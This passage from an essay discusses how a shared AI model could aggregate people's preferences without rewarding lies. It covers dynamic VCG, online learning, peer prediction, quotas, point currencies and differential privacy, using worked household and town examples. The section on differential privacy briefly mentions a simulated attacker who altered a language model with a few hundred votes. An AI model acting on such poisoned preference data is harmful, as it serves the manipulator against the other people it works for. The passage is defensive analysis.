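The balanced version still requires private preferences, independent information and known probabilities. It also protects people less than the dynamic pivot mechanism, under which everybody always does at least as well by staying as by leaving. A housemate who rarely gets her way might prefer to leave the balanced arrangement. Athey and Segal found that people who are patient enough will stay under certain conditions, roughly that everybody's circumstances keep changing, so nobody is permanently on the losing side. That may be true of a household, but it is less likely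 in a public service where some residents always need more than others.

### Learning the probabilities while the mechanism runs

An assistant that is still learning doesn't know the probabilities needed to calculate these payments. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) presents an algorithm for a seller who has to learn them. The market moves between states according to unknown probabilities and never restarts, and bidders learn what an item is worth to them only after receiving it.

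The algorithm works in stretches of increasing length. At the start of each, the seller introduces a new allocation rule and lets the market settle without charging anybody. The seller then charges prices, collects bids and uses them to improve the rule for the next stretch. The seller keeps trying every allocation at least occasionally, because it has to estimate what would have happened without each bidder, which it can't observe directly.

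The measure of performance is regret, which here means the welfare lost compared with a seller who knew everything from the start. If the seller knows the number of rounds T in advance, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. With eight times as many rounds, the total loss is therefore about four times as large, but the loss per round is about half. Earlier work found that no algorithm can beat this rate, even in simpler settings.

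A bidder can't raise her long-run average payoff by lying if the other bidders' bids depend only on the current state of the market and the allocation. Her total gain from lying could still grow, as long as it grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The condition on other bidders is a bigger problem for a shared assistant, because it excludes people who respond to what others did last week, as Maya's colleagues might if they noticed that low bids kept prices down. The method would suit a city that allocates charging points among thousands of drivers better than a household of three.

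*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who are paid to label data, for example by saying whether a photo shows a cat or a tiger. The assistant can't check most of the answers, so it compares each worker's answer with another worker's. Suppose both animals are equally common, each worker who looks carefully is right 90% of the time, and looking carefully takes effort worth 0.1. A worker who sees a cat should expect an 82% chance that another worker sees one too. If matching answers earn 1 and different answers lose 1, an honest worker expects to gain 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54. Guessing without looking earns nothing on average, and looking and then lying loses 0.74.

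The assistant could pay much less. With 5/32 in place of 1, the payment for honest work would just cover the cost of looking. But if the workers were right only 80% of the time, the smaller payment would no longer cover that cost and they would stop looking, while the larger one would still leave them 0.26 after it. The extra money keeps honest work worthwhile when the assistant doesn't know how accurate the workers are. Han and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with generous payments and reduces them as it learns how often people agree. With high probability, honesty stays best for everybody in every round. The overpayment grows roughly in proportion to N√T for N people and T rounds, and no method with the same guarantee can improve on that rate by much.

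The guarantee covers every round because the model assumes workers care only about the current one. A worker who looked ahead might answer carelessly for a while to keep the assistant's payments high. The workers also don't care what the assistant does with their labels, whereas principals do because the results affect them. The algorithm also needs a starting period in which the assistant knows the right answers, which took about 100,000 rounds in a simulation of a million. These conditions may describe paid data labelling reasonably well, but they leave out most of the reasons people have to shape an assistant that works for them.

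### What people learn from the assistant

People also learn about the assistant from what it does. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives an example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low, where both are equally likely. A buyer values the product at 1 or ½, and is twice as likely to have the higher value when demand is high. The seller gives the product away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high, and the buyer must agree before learning the price.

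A buyer who values the product at 1 puts the chance of high demand at two thirds, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer who values it at ½ puts the chance at one third and expects to pay ½. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller collects the product's full value to them. But if demand stays the same and the seller repeats the offer, this works only once, because a buyer who has paid 1.5 knows that the price will be 1.5 again and never returns.

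Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if people would still find it worthwhile to participate and be honest after learning everything its repeated use would reveal. They prove that if the hidden fact doesn't directly affect people's payoffs, the designer can do no better than to use, for each possible value of that fact, the rule that would be best if everybody knew it. An assistant that secretly gave one housemate's wishes more weight could not rely on the secret for long. The theory assumes that the rule stays fixed while people learn about it, so it doesn't account for the assistant also learning about them.

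A designer who keeps track of people's past reports can notice and punish anyone who reports a preference more often than they should. The mechanism then only has to discourage lies that leave the overall frequencies of reports unchanged, so it can work without money.

### Rationing strong claims

Suppose two housemates choose a film together every week and always disagree. Each week, each housemate is equally likely to care strongly or weakly, independently of the other. Getting her choice is worth 3 to her if she cares strongly and 1 if she doesn't. If they decided each week separately and the assistant favoured whoever claimed to care strongly, both would always claim to. The assistant would have to toss a coin, and they would get 2 a week between them on average. If both were honest, they would get 2.5.

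The assistant can link the decisions by giving each person ten strong claims to use over 20 weeks. If the other person uses claims half the time, a claim raises someone's chance of getting her film from 25% to 75%. That is worth 1.5 in a week when she cares strongly and 0.5 in a week when she doesn't. Without a limit, she would claim every week. Under the limit, using a claim when she doesn't care strongly leaves her one fewer for when she does, so she does best to save her claims for the weeks when she cares.

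Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that, with enough independent decisions of the same kind, quotas like this bring people close to the outcome they would reach if everybody were honest. With few decisions, chance can leave a relatively large gap between a person's quota and the number of strong preferences she has. If each housemate gets two claims over four weeks, the average gap is 0.75, or 19% of the weeks. It falls to 9% over 20 weeks and 4% over 100.

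Honesty under a quota is therefore only approximate, and it breaks down near the end. Someone with three claims left and three weeks to go will use them all even if she cares little, while someone who has run out can't report a strong preference. An assistant learning from the claims should give those last weeks little weight.

Quotas are easy for a household to use, since nobody pays and everyone can understand the rule. The most serious objection is that the assistant has to know in advance how often each person should feel strongly. A housemate who is ill may have good reason to care about the temperature every day, but under a quota the assistant treats her eleventh honest claim as if it were a lie. A public service would face this problem on a much larger scale.

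### Points instead of money

An artificial currency lets people show more precisely how much they care. Each person gets a budget of points, bids them on decisions and gives up points when she wins. She can spend five on an evening that matters a great deal and none on the next, whereas a quota lets her report only a "strong" or "weak" preference. Since everybody starts with the same budget, wealth gives nobody an advantage. This makes points attractive for a team that repeatedly shares meeting rooms or computing time.

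Unlike money, points are worth only what they will later win, and this differs between people. Suppose tonight's film is worth 3 to both Ana and Ben. Ana expects to care about few evenings this month, so each point she saves would bring her only 0.5 later, while each point Ben saves would bring him 1. Ana is therefore willing to bid 6 points and Ben only 3, though they care equally about tonight. An assistant that assumed the bids measured preference would conclude that Ana cares twice as much. For an assistant that keeps learning, this error is worse than an occasional bad choice of film.

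Charging people points for the harm they cause others makes honesty worthwhile only when losing a point hurts everyone equally, so it doesn't solve the problem. Expiry dates make the problem worse, because people bid their leftover points on whatever comes last. If points never expire, people can hoard them, and the team has to decide how many a newcomer should get.

### Limiting one person's influence

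An assistant can also make lies less useful by limiting how much any one person's data affect it. Computer scientists call a rule ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. They developed the idea to protect privacy, but McSherry and Talwar pointed out in 2007 that it also limits what anybody can gain by lying. If payoffs are never negative, then

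expected payoff from lying ≤ e^ε × expected payoff from honesty.

With ε = 0.1, a lie can raise a person's expected payoff by at most about 10.5%, whatever the others do. This limit requires no payments and no knowledge of how preferences change.

McSherry and Talwar also gave a general way to build such a rule. If each person's payoff from an option lies between 0 and 1, and S is the sum of everyone's payoffs from that option, the assistant chooses the option with a probability proportional to exp(εS/2). One person can change each sum by at most 1, which keeps her influence within the limit.

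The rule works only for large groups. If three housemates all want tea rather than coffee, the assistant still serves coffee 46% of the time at ε = 0.1. In a town where 550 residents prefer one option and 450 the other, it follows the majority 99.3% of the time.

A more basic objection is that the limit also leaves residents little reason to be honest, since someone whose answer hardly matters loses almost nothing by answering at random. The objection is weaker when the assistant learns from demonstrations, because people then have another reason to behave naturally. If the assistant's decision is worth 0.6 to a resident, she can gain at most 0.063 by misleading it, so she won't mislead it if doing so would lower her payoff from her own behaviour by more than that. Collegial mechanisms rely on the same reasoning, but here the potential gain from misleading the assistant is much smaller.

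The protection weakens as one person contributes more rounds. If the assistant protects each round's record separately, someone who supplies k records can multiply the probability of an outcome by as much as e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the bound allows her expected payoff to double with seven records and to grow 20-fold with 30, which is almost no limit. The simulated attacker who changed a language model with a few hundred votes exploited this accumulation. The assistant can prevent it by protecting all of one person's records together, though she could get round this by using extra accounts.

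Reusing the data has the same effect. If the town makes a decision every day for a year from the same records, one resident's influence can add up over 365 decisions. To keep the year's total at ε = 0.1, the assistant would have to use about ε = 0.00027 each day. It would then need a majority of 36,500 residents, instead of 100, to follow the majority just as reliably. More careful accounting lowers this number, but it stays far above 100. This method could protect a few important decisions a year in a large city, but it would not work for an assistant that learns from the same three housemates every day.
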